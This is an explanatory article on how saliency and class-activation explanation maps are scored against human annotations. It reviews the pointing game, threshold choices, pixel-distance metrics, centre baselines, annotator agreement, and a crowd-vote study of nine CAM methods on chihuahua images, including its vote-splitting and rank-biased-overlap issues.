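*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the "pointing game", which uses only the brightest pixel of a map. If this pixel lies on an object of the right class, the map scores a hit. The final score is the share of hits in each class, averaged over the classes. The measure needs no threshold, and a map doesn't lose points for covering only the most distinctive part of an object. The paper also counted near misses of up to 15 pixels as hits, since a class activation map with 7 values along its shorter side is too coarse to show the peak's location precisely.

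The disadvantage is that the score depends on a single pixel, so maps A and B both score a hit on the dog. If the object is large, even a careless guess will land on it. Always pointing at the centre scored 69.5% on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, compared with 80.8% for CAM. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes the class score back through the network, scored 68.1% on one of the networks, which is worse than pointing at the centre. On COCO, where objects are often smaller and each picture contains more of them, the centre scored 27.7% and CAM 41.6%.

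The same paper shows how much a ranking can depend on the measure. Its new method, Excitation Backprop, has a contrastive version that subtracts the evidence for everything other than the chosen class. With GoogleNet, the contrastive version won the pointing game on PASCAL VOC with 85.1%, while the plain version scored 79.3%. But the contrastive version did worse at drawing a box around the main object in ImageNet pictures, failing on 57.0% of them compared with 38.7% for the plain version. This is probably because the subtraction leaves only the most distinctive parts bright, which is enough for pointing at an object but not for drawing a box around it.

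### The threshold problem

A graded map has no edge, so computing an IoU requires a threshold, and there is no agreed rule for choosing one. Zhou and colleagues keep everything above 20% of the map's maximum. For one method, Boggust and colleagues keep pixels more than one standard deviation above the mean, and for another they keep the five most important patches. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, keep the top 50% of the map. If this means half of all pixels and the radiologists' box covers 10% of the X-ray, at most a fifth of the highlighted area can lie inside the box, however good the map is.

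For one photograph of a chihuahua, Costa and colleagues got an IoU of 0.84 when they kept Grad-CAM values above 0.1 and 0.82 when they kept those above 0.2. Higher thresholds gave lower IoUs, and the thresholds that worked best here didn't carry over to other pictures and methods. The best threshold also varied in the Excitation Backprop paper, which set it to a multiple of each map's mean and searched for the best multiple for each method on separate pictures. These multiples ranged from 0 to 5, so using the same one for every method would have given some an unfair advantage.

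In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) investigated how much of the field's reported progress came from such choices. They studied methods that locate objects after training only on image labels. Several papers had tried to improve on CAM by making the network spread its map over more of the object, for example by hiding the most distinctive part during training. On ImageNet, the published share of pictures for which a method predicted both the right class and a good box had risen from 43.6% to 48.7%.

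Choe and colleagues retested CAM and five later methods with three networks and three image collections. Every method got 30 random tries at its settings, judged on the same small set of annotated pictures. The whole comparison took about 9,000 hours of GPU time. They then scored each method at its best threshold:

1. Pick a threshold, cut every map at that value and draw a box around the largest connected piece.
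2. Count the share of pictures in which this box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with a human box.
3. Repeat this for all thresholds and report the highest share.

For OpenImages, which has exact object masks, they calculated precision and recall at every threshold and reported the area under the resulting curve.

| | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Best of the five later methods | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.5 |
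| Network trained on 5 to 10 annotated pictures per class | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |
| Blob in the centre of the picture | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |

One later method did best on the bird images, and another did best on the other two collections. Averaged across all the tests, the best of the five later methods beat CAM by only 0.2 points, and three were worse than CAM. The later methods' maps looked different from CAM's, but at the right threshold their boxes were hardly better. On a picture of a duck, the best thresholds for three methods were 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35, so a fixed threshold of 0.2 would have suited some methods better than others.

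Finding the best threshold requires human boxes, so these scores show how well a map could locate objects if its threshold were already tuned. Sometimes no threshold works. Choe and colleagues give the example of a network that associates ducks more strongly with water than with ducks' feet. An accurate map then has higher values on the water than on the feet, so any threshold that keeps the feet also keeps the water. The map would lose points for failing to localise the duck, even though it would be correct as an explanation of the network.

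### Differences between pixel values

Costa and colleagues avoided thresholds by comparing the full maps, and they tried twelve distance measures. In the formulas below, $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the values of the explanation map and the human heatmap at pixel $i$, and both lie between 0 and 1.

The Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences:

$$d = \sum_i |u_i - v_i|$$

Dividing the sum of absolute differences by the number of pixels gives the mean absolute error, which ranks the maps of one picture in the same order as the sum. One pixel that is off by 1 counts as much as ten pixels that are each off by 0.1, so low values wrongly spread over a large background can add as much error as missing the dog's face.

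The Euclidean distance squares the differences first:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i (u_i - v_i)^2}$$

The Euclidean distance squares each pixel's error, so one pixel that is off by 1 counts as much as a hundred pixels that are off by 0.1. Large local errors therefore matter more, and faint, widespread errors matter less, than when absolute errors are summed. The squared Euclidean distance leaves out the square root, but it ranks the maps of a picture identically because squaring preserves the order of non-negative numbers. Costa and colleagues also used the Minkowski distance with an exponent of 3, which gives large errors more weight than the Euclidean distance does.

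The Chebyshev distance takes this to the extreme and keeps only the single largest difference:

$$d = \max_i |u_i - v_i|$$

Chebyshev distance, the largest difference at any single pixel, is of little use here. A class activation map lacks the sharp edges of a box, so almost every map is badly wrong at some pixel. For one of the chihuahua photographs, seven of the nine maps tied for the best Chebyshev score.

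The Canberra distance divides each pixel's difference by the sum of the two values:

$$d = \sum_i \frac{|u_i - v_i|}{u_i + v_i}$$

If the heatmap is 0 at a pixel and the explanation map is 0.01, the pixel adds 1 to the distance, the same as if the explanation map were 1. The distance therefore depends heavily on whether a method sets its background to exactly zero.

### Why weighted Jaccard and Bray-Curtis give the same ranking

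Both of these distances relate the error to how bright the two maps are overall. Bray-Curtis divides the Manhattan distance by the sum of all values in both maps. Weighted Jaccard extends IoU to graded maps by using the smaller value at each pixel as the intersection and the larger one as the union:

$$b = \frac{\sum_i |u_i - v_i|}{\sum_i (u_i + v_i)}, \qquad w = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \min(v_i, u_i)}{\sum_i \max(v_i, u_i)}$$

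One formula is a function of the other. Ecologists have long used both to compare the species at two sites. R Documentation's *Dissimilarity Indices for Community Ecologists*, the manual of an ecology package, gives the relation as $w = 2b/(1+b)$.

The proof needs only three sums, which another page of the manual, R Documentation's *designdist {vegan}*, also uses to define these distances. Let $U$ be the sum of the explanation map, $V$ the sum of the heatmap and $J$ the sum of the smaller values, $\sum_i \min(u_i, v_i)$. At every pixel, the difference is the sum of the two values minus twice the smaller one, and the larger value is the sum minus the smaller one. Therefore

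$$b = \frac{U + V - 2J}{U + V}, \qquad w = 1 - \frac{J}{U + V - J} = \frac{U + V - 2J}{U + V - J}$$

The equation for $b$ says that $U + V - 2J = b(U+V)$, and so $J = (1-b)(U+V)/2$. Subtracting this from $U + V$ gives $U + V - J = (1+b)(U+V)/2$. Putting both results into the formula for $w$ yields

$$w = \frac{b(U+V)}{(1+b)(U+V)/2} = \frac{2b}{1+b} = 2 - \frac{2}{1+b}$$

The last form increases with $b$, so the two distances always rank the maps for a given image in the same order. For binary regions, $w$ is 1 minus the IoU and $b$ is 1 minus the Dice score, so IoU and Dice also give the same ranking.

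In Costa and colleagues' results, weighted Jaccard and Bray-Curtis have identical counts throughout, as do Euclidean and squared Euclidean. The twelve distances therefore produce at most ten different sets of counts, and agreement within either pair isn't independent support for a ranking.

Bray-Curtis and weighted Jaccard distances rank methods in the same order on a single picture, but their averages over several pictures can rank them differently. Suppose one method has Bray-Curtis distances of 0.2 and 0.6 on two pictures and another has 0.39 on both. The second method has the lower average Bray-Curtis distance, 0.39 against 0.40, but the first has the lower average weighted Jaccard distance, 0.54 against 0.56.

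### Comparing the pattern instead of the values

The remaining distances between graded maps ignore overall brightness. Doubling every value in a map changes none of them.

*Cosine distance* treats each map as a long list of numbers and measures the angle between the two lists:

$$d = 1 - \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

*Correlation distance* applies the same formula after subtracting each map's mean from its values, which gives 1 minus the ordinary correlation. Adding a constant to a map doesn't change the distance either, so a uniformly grey background doesn't make a map score worse than a black one would. Missing a bright area and highlighting a dark one increase the distance by about the same amount.

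*Jensen-Shannon distance* first divides each map by its sum, so that the values become probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$. It then compares both with their average $m$:

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{D(p \,\|\, m) + D(q \,\|\, m)}{2}}, \qquad D(p \,\|\, m) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is hard to use directly on the two maps because it becomes infinite if one map is zero where the other isn't. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) show that the problem is severe even with a tiny constant added to prevent infinities. They study models that predict where people look, and their reference is a map of where people did look. When they set a quarter of the reference's brighter pixels to zero, the altered map still had a correlation of 0.85 with the original, but its Kullback-Leibler score was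 worse than that of a uniform map. The Jensen-Shannon distance avoids this problem because it compares each map with the average of the two, which is zero only where both maps are. The distance can't exceed the square root of ln 2, about 0.83.

### Near misses and far misses

All the graded distances so far compare each pixel only with the pixel at the same position in the other map. Suppose everyone boxed the dog's head, and an explanation highlights a block of the same size two columns to the right. The Manhattan distance is 8, because four cells are wrongly bright and four wrongly dark. If the block is four columns to the right, at the other end of the dog, the distance is still 8.

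The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, can tell these cases apart. It treats brightness as piles of earth and finds the cheapest way to turn one map into the other, where the cost is the amount moved times the distance:

$$d = \min_{f} \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\, d_{ij}$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is the amount of brightness moved from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is how far apart they are. If both maps have a total brightness of 1, the distance is 2 for the first block and 4 for the second. Of the eight measures that Bylinskii and colleagues studied, this is the only one that grows with spatial distance.

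If people looked at two separate places, this measure can score a map that is bright somewhere between them better than a map that gets one of the two exactly right. It is also slow to compute. A 224 by 224 pixel image has about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels, so researchers would normally shrink the maps first.

Another version of the Wasserstein distance ignores position. If software receives each map as a plain list of pixel values, it compares how often each brightness level occurs, which amounts to sorting both lists and averaging the differences. Map A then has a distance of 0 from a map that highlights four cells of empty background, because both consist of four ones and 32 zeros.

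Costa and colleagues define their Wasserstein distance in its one-dimensional form, as an integral over pairs of single numbers. If their code applied it to flattened pixel values, the distance compared only the distribution of brightness values in the explanation and the human heatmap, regardless of where the bright areas were.

### One annotator can change the winner

The following table gives the distances (lower is better) for maps A and B, first with the rest of the dog at 0.6 in the heatmap and then at 0.4. The second heatmap differs only in that one of the five people boxed the head instead of the whole dog.

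| Distance | A (head), rest at 0.6 | B (dog), rest at 0.6 | A (head), rest at 0.4 | B (dog), rest at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 12 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Euclidean | 2.68 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 2.68 |
| Chebyshev | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Weighted Jaccard | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Bray-Curtis | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Cosine | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Correlation | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
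| Jensen-Shannon | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Wasserstein on flattened values | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

With the rest of the dog at 0.6, map B is closer to the heatmap by every measure. At 0.4, map A is closer by Manhattan and Euclidean distance, map B is still closer by weighted Jaccard and cosine, and the two maps tie on correlation, at 0.79. So one person reading "mark the chihuahua" as "mark what makes it a chihuahua" can reverse the ranking of the two methods, depending on the formula.

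Map B scores higher on weighted Jaccard because the metric divides the error by the union. Map B's error of 12 is larger than map A's error of 8, but the union is 24 for map B and only 12 for map A. With 50 annotators, map A would score better by Manhattan distance if fewer than 25 people boxed the whole dog, by correlation if fewer than 20 did, and by weighted Jaccard or cosine if no more than 14 did.

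The tie in correlation also depends on how the picture is framed, even when the boxes and explanations stay the same, because the means change with the amount of background. Cropping away one of the two background rows raises map A's correlation to 0.83 and lowers map B's to 0.71. Placing the same dog in a picture of 12 by 12 cells gives 0.75 for map A and 0.90 for map B.

Normalisation can also decide which map is closer to the human heatmap. If each map sums to 1 instead of peaking at 1, the Manhattan distances at 0.4 are 1.33 for map A and 0.33 for map B, so map B is now closer. A study therefore has to state both its distance and its normalisation, and a ranking is more trustworthy if it holds when either one is changed. Costa and colleagues instead chose among their distances by how well each agreed with people's votes, and Manhattan and correlation agreed best.

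### Scores for maps that explain nothing

A distance of 8 or a correlation of 0.79 is hard to interpret without knowing what a worthless map would score. On the grid with the rest of the dog at 0.6, a map of random values between 0 and 1 has an average Manhattan distance of 13.2, only slightly worse than the 12 of map A, which correctly found the dog's head. A grey map, with 0.5 everywhere except for one white cell on the head, has a distance of 9.5, which is better than map A's. Manhattan distance favours such maps because a value of 0.5 is always at most 0.5 from the human value. The grey map's correlation is only 0.28, compared with 0.58 for map A and 0.93 for map B.

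A blob or box in the centre of the picture is a harder baseline to beat, because photographers tend to put their subject there. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) drew a centred rectangle covering half the picture on every ImageNet validation image. They counted a box as wrong if its IoU with every human box was 0.5 or less. The rectangle was wrong on 46.3% of the images. CAM was wrong on 48.1% and layer-wise relevance propagation on 57.8%, even though the researchers who computed those two error rates had tried several ways of thresholding the maps. Dabkowski and Gal's new method was wrong on 36.9%.

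A box around the entire picture was wrong on only 59.7% of the images. Its IoU is the share of the picture that the human box covers, so the human box must fill more than half of the picture in about 40% of the images. These images are of little help in telling good maps from bad ones.

In tests by Choe and colleagues, CAM did beat a centred blob on ImageNet, by 11 points. They used different networks and tuned CAM's settings, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the blob scored 52.5%, so most of CAM's 63.5% isn't evidence that it located the object.

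Human marks tend towards the centre of the image in newer collections too. In *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (October 2026), Berger, Chechik and Dalal examined 1,800 pairs of images and questions for which people had boxed the regions that matter for the answer. They divided each image into a grid and compared the outermost ring of patches with the interior. The ring received 0.53 times the share of human boxes expected from its area, and the interior 1.14 times. The attention of four vision-language models showed the opposite pattern, with 1.18 to 1.50 times the expected share in the ring and 0.82 to 0.95 times in the interior. Moving a model's map towards the centre would therefore tend to improve its agreement with people, whether or not it made the map a better explanation.

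Berger and colleagues controlled for this possibility when they trained a model to attend to the objects it mentions. They trained another copy to attend to a fixed rectangle in the centre. This copy averaged 63.4 over 25 benchmarks, about the same as a copy trained without any attention target (63.5), while their method reached 64.3. Someone who evaluates explanation maps can similarly report the score of a centred rectangle next to every method's score.

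Two more controls use heatmaps that have realistic shapes but don't match the picture. One is to score each explanation map against the annotation heatmap of a different picture. If the score barely gets worse, the map agrees with where people usually draw boxes, not with what they marked in this picture. The other is to shift the heatmap and score the shifted copy as if it were an explanation. Moving the grid's heatmap up by one row, a sixth of the picture's height, gives a Manhattan distance of 8.8 from the original. Map B's distance of 8 is therefore nearly as large as the error from misplacing a perfect map by one row.

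### Agreement between people as the upper limit

At the other end of the scale, a map can't be expected to match people better than they match each other. The simplest reference is a single annotator's box, scored as if it were an explanation map. In the grid example, these boxes are maps A and B themselves, with distances of 12 and 8 from the heatmap. The average over the five people is 9.6. The grey map, at 9.5, does slightly better than the average annotator, so reaching the human level by Manhattan distance would prove nothing here. (In a real study, the heatmap should leave out the person being scored, because otherwise it contains their own box.)

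Bylinskii and colleagues ran both kinds of comparison on 300 photographs, using gaze data from 39 people. Histogram intersection, in the table below, is 1 minus the Bray-Curtis distance between the two maps when each is scaled to sum to 1.

| What predicts where people look | Correlation (higher is better) | Histogram intersection (higher is better) | Kullback-Leibler (lower is better) | Earth mover's (lower is better) |
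|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gaze of one other person | 0.53 | 0.38 | 6.19 | 3.48 |
| A centred blob | 0.38 | 0.45 | 1.24 | 3.72 |
| The gaze map of another photograph | 0.20 | 0.34 | 6.12 | 4.59 |
| A uniform map | 0.00 | 0.33 | 2.09 | 6.35 |

A blob that is the same for every photograph predicts gaze better than a real person does when scored by histogram intersection or Kullback-Leibler divergence. One person looks at only a few spots, and these two measures penalize everything that person missed. The person scores better than the blob on correlation and earth mover's distance.

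One person's data is too noisy to set the limit on how well a map can score against a whole crowd. Bylinskii and colleagues therefore measured how well one group of people predicts another of the same size, for groups of 1 to 19, and extrapolated the curve to infinitely many people. This method extends the comparison between two halves of a crowd, which uses only one group size.

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) uses a simpler figure, the average correlation between the maps of two individual people, calculated separately for each image. This shows which images have an obvious focus and which are ambiguous. The paper also divides a model's improvement by the room it had left:

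$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}}{1 - r_{\text{old}}}$$

A rise in correlation from 0.40 to 0.55 is then a gain of 0.15 / (1 − 0.40) = 0.25. This assumes that an explanation can reach a correlation of 1. If heatmaps from two large groups of people would correlate at only 0.8, the more realistic denominator is 0.8 − 0.4, and the gain is 0.38.

For chest X-rays, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings as the reference, and three others independently outlined the same findings as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM's average IoU with the reference was 24% lower than the second group's. In the pointing game, where the second group also picked the single most representative point, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 29% lower. The IoU gap was largest, at 76%, for lung lesions, which are often small.

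On two of the ten findings, however, Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the second group. For one of them, consolidation (a filling of the lung's air spaces), its IoU was more than twice as high, probably because radiologists draw the edges of such diffuse findings very differently from one another. In the pointing game, which doesn't depend on edges, Grad-CAM didn't score significantly higher than the radiologists on any finding.

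## A complete study on seventeen chihuahua images

Costa and colleagues had no obvious way to choose among twelve distances, so they used a vote. One crowd had drawn the boxes that became the annotation heatmaps, and a second crowd voted for the best explanation map for each picture. The researchers then ranked the nine explanation methods by each distance and looked for the distance whose ranking was closest to the vote.

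Unlike this study, most comparisons with human marks don't check whether people would agree with the ranking a formula produces. Researchers usually pick the formula because others have used it. The study also covers methods that mask the image and run the network again, whereas an earlier comparison by Morrison, Mehra and Perer covered only Grad-CAM and XRAI. It keeps the maps graded instead of cutting them at a threshold, and its code is public.

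### Pictures, boxes and maps

The pictures come from ImageNet's chihuahua class, which has 1,300 training images. Costa and colleagues chose chihuahuas because people in many countries recognise them and because their fur is often similar in colour to the background. They also wanted to see how the methods would handle features such as the eyes and snout. They kept only pictures with a single ImageNet box and drew 20 of them at random.

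ResNet-50 labelled 17 of the 20 images correctly. It misclassified the other three as a soft-coated wheaten terrier, a redbone and a West Highland white terrier, with a confidence of at most 11.1%, and the researchers excluded them. On the remaining 17, its confidence in "Chihuahua" ranged from 20.4% to 56.7%, even though the images came from its training set. Excluding the errors keeps the comparison simple, but it leaves out the cases where people most need explanations and where a faithful map is probably more likely to differ from the boxes.

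Fifty workers on Appen, a platform for paid online tasks, then drew a box around the chihuahua in each of the 17 pictures. The researchers made heatmaps by counting overlapping boxes and computed the nine explanation maps with TorchCAM.

Computing all 17 maps took 12.7 seconds with Grad-CAM and almost 52 minutes with Score-CAM. SS-CAM took 34 times as long as Score-CAM, and IS-CAM 9 times. These ratios are close to TorchCAM's defaults of 35 noisy copies for SS-CAM and ten steps for IS-CAM, so the study probably used them. If so, SS-CAM's masks consisted mostly of noise, and its results may be a poor guide to how the method performs with more sensible settings.

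### Distances on one photograph

For one photograph, n02085620_5542, Costa and colleagues give the distances for all nine maps under all twelve formulas. SS-CAM is nearest to the annotation heatmap by eight of the formulas. These eight include two pairs that always give the same ranking (weighted Jaccard with Bray-Curtis, and Euclidean with squared Euclidean), so they amount to six separate results.

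The researchers rescaled each distance so that the nearest map gets 0 and the farthest gets 1. This hides how far apart the maps are, because a tiny gap and a huge one both fill the whole scale. For the Euclidean distance, however, the gap can be worked out from the two rescaled versions. If $E$ is a map's Euclidean distance, $e$ its rescaled value and $s$ the rescaled value of the squared distance, then

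$$\frac{s}{e} = \frac{E + E_{\min}}{E_{\max} + E_{\min}}, \qquad E = E_{\min} + e\,(E_{\max} - E_{\min})$$

Grad-CAM has $e = 0.7767$ and $s = 0.7604$. Solving for the ratio gives $E_{\max}/E_{\min} \approx 1.21$, and the other methods' values give nearly the same ratio. The farthest map, Grad-CAM++, was therefore only about 21% farther from the heatmap than the nearest. IS-CAM and Score-CAM differed by less than 1%. With gaps this small, the ranking could partly change if another fifty people drew the boxes.

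For this photograph, 22 of 50 people voted for IS-CAM. IS-CAM was also the map nearest to the boxes by correlation distance. It was second nearest by Manhattan distance, just behind Score-CAM, but second farthest of the nine by Minkowski distance. So whether the boxes and the voters seem to agree on this picture depends on the distance formula.

### The vote

The voters were 50 people on Prolific, another platform for paid online studies. For each picture, they saw nine copies of the photograph, each with a different method's map laid over it. The maps had no names, and their positions changed from person to person and from picture to picture. Participants had to choose exactly one map, the one they thought best explained the most important parts of the chihuahua. With 17 pictures, this gave 850 votes.

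| Method | Votes | Pictures on which it came first | Time to compute 17 maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 174 | 4 | 51 min 47 s |
| SS-CAM | 129 | 3 | 29 h 8 min |
| IS-CAM | 128 | 4 | 8 h 5 min |
| LayerCAM | 87 | 4 | 14.9 s |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 85 | 1 | 34.2 s |
| Grad-CAM++ | 70 | 1 | 13.0 s |
| CAM | 68 | 0 | 10.7 s |
| XGrad-CAM | 55 | 0 | 14.0 s |
| Grad-CAM | 54 | 0 | 12.7 s |

Costa and colleagues conclude that LayerCAM, Score-CAM and IS-CAM are the best methods, with four first places each, and point out that the popular Grad-CAM came last. Both conclusions are based only on the votes. The paper uses the boxes only to compare the distances with one another. Because it gives distance results for just two of the pictures, readers can't tell which methods would have matched the boxes best overall.

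LayerCAM's win is doubtful because it got only 87 votes in total, fewer than the 94 each method would have received if people had spread their votes evenly. Coming first among nine maps takes at least 6 of a picture's 50 votes, so LayerCAM got at most 63 votes across the 13 pictures it didn't win, fewer than five per picture. It seems to have suited a few pictures and not the rest. SS-CAM won one fewer picture than LayerCAM but got 42 more votes. Score-CAM and IS-CAM did well in both pictures won and total votes.

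### Two copies of the same map

Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM had exactly the same distances on all 17 pictures. Mathematically, the two methods should produce identical maps for the last block of ResNet-50, but Costa and colleagues couldn't find the cause and suspected a bug in TorchCAM. The voters were therefore choosing among eight different maps, one of which appeared twice.

This matters because of vote splitting. Under the plurality rule, everyone has one vote and the option with the most votes wins, so similar options take votes from each other. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) gives an example. Of 100 voters, 62 prefer candidate a and 38 prefer candidate b, so a wins. Then a near-copy of a joins the election, and the 62 voters split between the two, 28 for one and 34 for the other. Now b wins with 38 votes, although nobody has changed their mind about a and b.

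Tideman made this a formal requirement in 1987, as *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) explains. Two candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. Removing one of them should not change the result, except that the other should win if the removed clone was the winner. Plurality fails this requirement, but how much damage a clone does depends on how voters order the pair. *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (Goto, 2026) shows that plurality is unaffected if every voter places the new clone directly below the original, because the original then keeps all its first places. In the chihuahua vote, neither copy had such an advantage. They got 54 and 55 votes, which suggests that people couldn't tell them apart.

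The two copies of the Grad-CAM map have 109 votes together. That total would put the map fourth of eight, ahead of LayerCAM and slightly above an even share of 106. Its last place is therefore not evidence that people liked it least.

The combined figure may overstate the map's support, though, because some votes may be careless clicks, and a map that appears twice collects twice as many of those. If everybody had clicked at random, the pair would have received 189 votes. At the other extreme, if people chose these two copies only by random clicking, removing one copy would spread its 54 votes evenly over the eight remaining maps. The other copy would then have about 62 votes and still be in last place. The totals fit anything between these two cases. Repeating the vote with eight maps would show how many votes a single copy receives.

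Nearly identical maps cause a milder version of the same problem. The three methods that run the network on masked images got 431 votes in total, and the other six got 419. People who preferred the second type of map split their votes among six similar versions, so each version's total looks low. Random clicking would have given the three masking methods only 283 votes, so people did seem to prefer their maps on these pictures, but the individual totals exaggerate the preference.

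If the participants had ranked all nine maps, researchers could have measured how similar voters considered any two maps. One of Delemazure's measures is the share of voters who don't rank two candidates next to each other. It is 0 for perfect clones, and with nine candidates it always averages 78% over all pairs. Rankings would also allow a different voting rule, such as instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes its votes to each voter's next choice. Instant-runoff voting handles perfect clones correctly, but Delemazure proves that with four or more candidates it can still fail for approximate clones. In data from Scottish elections, mini-juries and figure skating, Delemazure finds that the closer two candidates are to being perfect clones, the less likely removing one of them is to change the result.

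Grad-CAM did much better in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022), which compared eight explanation methods on ten networks using automatic tests, including one of how well the maps locate objects. Grad-CAM and RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image, had the best average ranks, and the paper recommends Grad-CAM for any convolutional network. This doesn't contradict the vote, since the tests didn't measure people's preferences. Grad-CAM was also the only class activation map among the eight, so the comparison included none of the variants that beat it in the chihuahua vote.

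### How alike two rankings are

For each picture, Costa and colleagues ranked the methods by each distance and by votes, then compared the distance rankings with the vote ranking using rank-biased overlap. *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) introduced this measure for lists that may be incomplete or share only some members, such as the results of two search engines. The chihuahua rankings can differ in length because the vote ranking leaves out methods that got no votes on a picture.

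The calculation goes down both lists together. At depth $d$, the agreement $A_d$ is the number of items that appear in the first $d$ places of both lists, divided by $d$. Rank-biased overlap is a weighted sum of these agreements:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

*The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) calls $p$ the persistence. The lower $p$ is, the more weight goes to the top of the lists, and at $p = 0$ only the first place counts. Costa and colleagues report 1 minus the rank-biased overlap, so 0 means identical rankings.

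For the photograph n02085620_1312, the Manhattan ranking was closest to the vote, with a score of 0.3347. The following table reworks this number.

| Depth | Next in the people's ranking | Next in the Manhattan ranking | Methods in both lists so far | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LayerCAM | CAM | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | CAM | LayerCAM | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | XGrad-CAM | Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Score-CAM | Grad-CAM | 2 | 0.50 |
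| 5 | Grad-CAM | XGrad-CAM | 4 | 0.80 |
| 6 | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM | 5 | 0.83 |
| 7 | IS-CAM | IS-CAM | 6 | 0.86 |

The plain average of the seven agreements is 0.6653, and 1 minus this is 0.3347. The same calculation reproduces the scores of the other eleven distances on this picture.

Costa and colleagues label this setting $p = 1.0$ and list the weights of the first three positions as 0%. The formula gives these weights because the factor $1-p$ is zero, but they would make the similarity of every pair of rankings 0. The printed scores show that the software instead gave all seven depths equal weight. The formula also approaches equal weights as $p$ rises towards 1 if the sum stops at depth 7 and is divided by the total weight.

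Costa and colleagues prefer values of $p$ between 0.5 and 0.8 because they want the first three places to matter most. For $p = 0.8$, they list the importance of those places as 20%, 16% and 12.8%. These percentages match the expression $(1-p)p^{d-1}$, which *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) uses for the weight of a depth, not of a place. In rank-biased overlap, a method in first place counts at depth 1 and again at every later depth, so the top places matter more than these percentages suggest. For two identical lists of seven, the first three places contribute 85% of the score at $p = 0.8$ and still 75% when all depths have equal weight. The results at "1.0" also depend mainly on the top of the ranking, so there is little reason to set them aside.

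For comparison with the score of 0.3347, a random ordering of the nine methods would have an average agreement of $d/9$ at depth $d$ and an average score of 0.556 on this picture. Eight of the twelve distances scored worse than that. Seven of those eight ranked SS-CAM and Smooth Grad-CAM++ in the top two places, though none of the 50 voters had chosen either map for this picture.

Tied methods add some noise. In all twelve distance rankings for this picture, Grad-CAM comes before XGrad-CAM although their distances are equal, so the software apparently breaks ties in a fixed order. The voters ranked XGrad-CAM third and Grad-CAM fifth. Swapping the two in the Manhattan ranking would raise the agreement at depth 4 to 0.75 and improve the score from 0.3347 to 0.2990.

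Corsi and Urbano show that breaking ties by a fixed criterion can inflate similarity, because tied items then appear in the same order in both lists. When one ranking serves as the reference, they recommend averaging over all possible orders of the tied items. Moffat and colleagues provide software that does this. Averaging over both orders of the tied pair in the Manhattan ranking gives 0.317. This doesn't fix another problem with the voters' ranking, which placed two identical maps two places apart. Other gaps of that size may not reflect real differences either.

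### Which distance matched the voters

For each of the twelve distances, Costa and colleagues counted the pictures on which its ranking was closest to the people's ranking. Distances can tie for closest on a picture, so the columns add up to more than 17.

| Distance | $p=0$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.8$ | $p=0.9$ | "$p=1.0$" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Manhattan | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
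| Wasserstein | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Minkowski | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Cosine | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Weighted Jaccard, Bray-Curtis (each) | 7 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Euclidean, squared Euclidean (each) | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Canberra | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Chebyshev | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

They name Manhattan and correlation as the two best because each has 6 pictures at $p = 0.5$ and at $p = 0.8$. Correlation also does fairly well at the other settings, but Manhattan falls to 4 at $p = 0.9$, the same as cosine and Minkowski. Cosine leads when all depths have equal weight.

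Manhattan was best on six pictures and cosine on four, which is a very small difference. If these were ten different pictures and the two distances were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 4 would still happen about three times in four. If the true rates were 6 in 17 and 4 in 17, a study would need roughly 330 pictures for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only Chebyshev falls clearly behind. A split of 6 to 0 would happen by chance about 3% of the time, before allowing for the many possible comparisons between distances.

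Wasserstein is one picture behind the two leaders. This is a problem if the code applies it to flattened pixel values, because a distance that doesn't distinguish the dog from the background would then have done almost as well as they did. The repository is public, so other researchers can check this and recompute the result.

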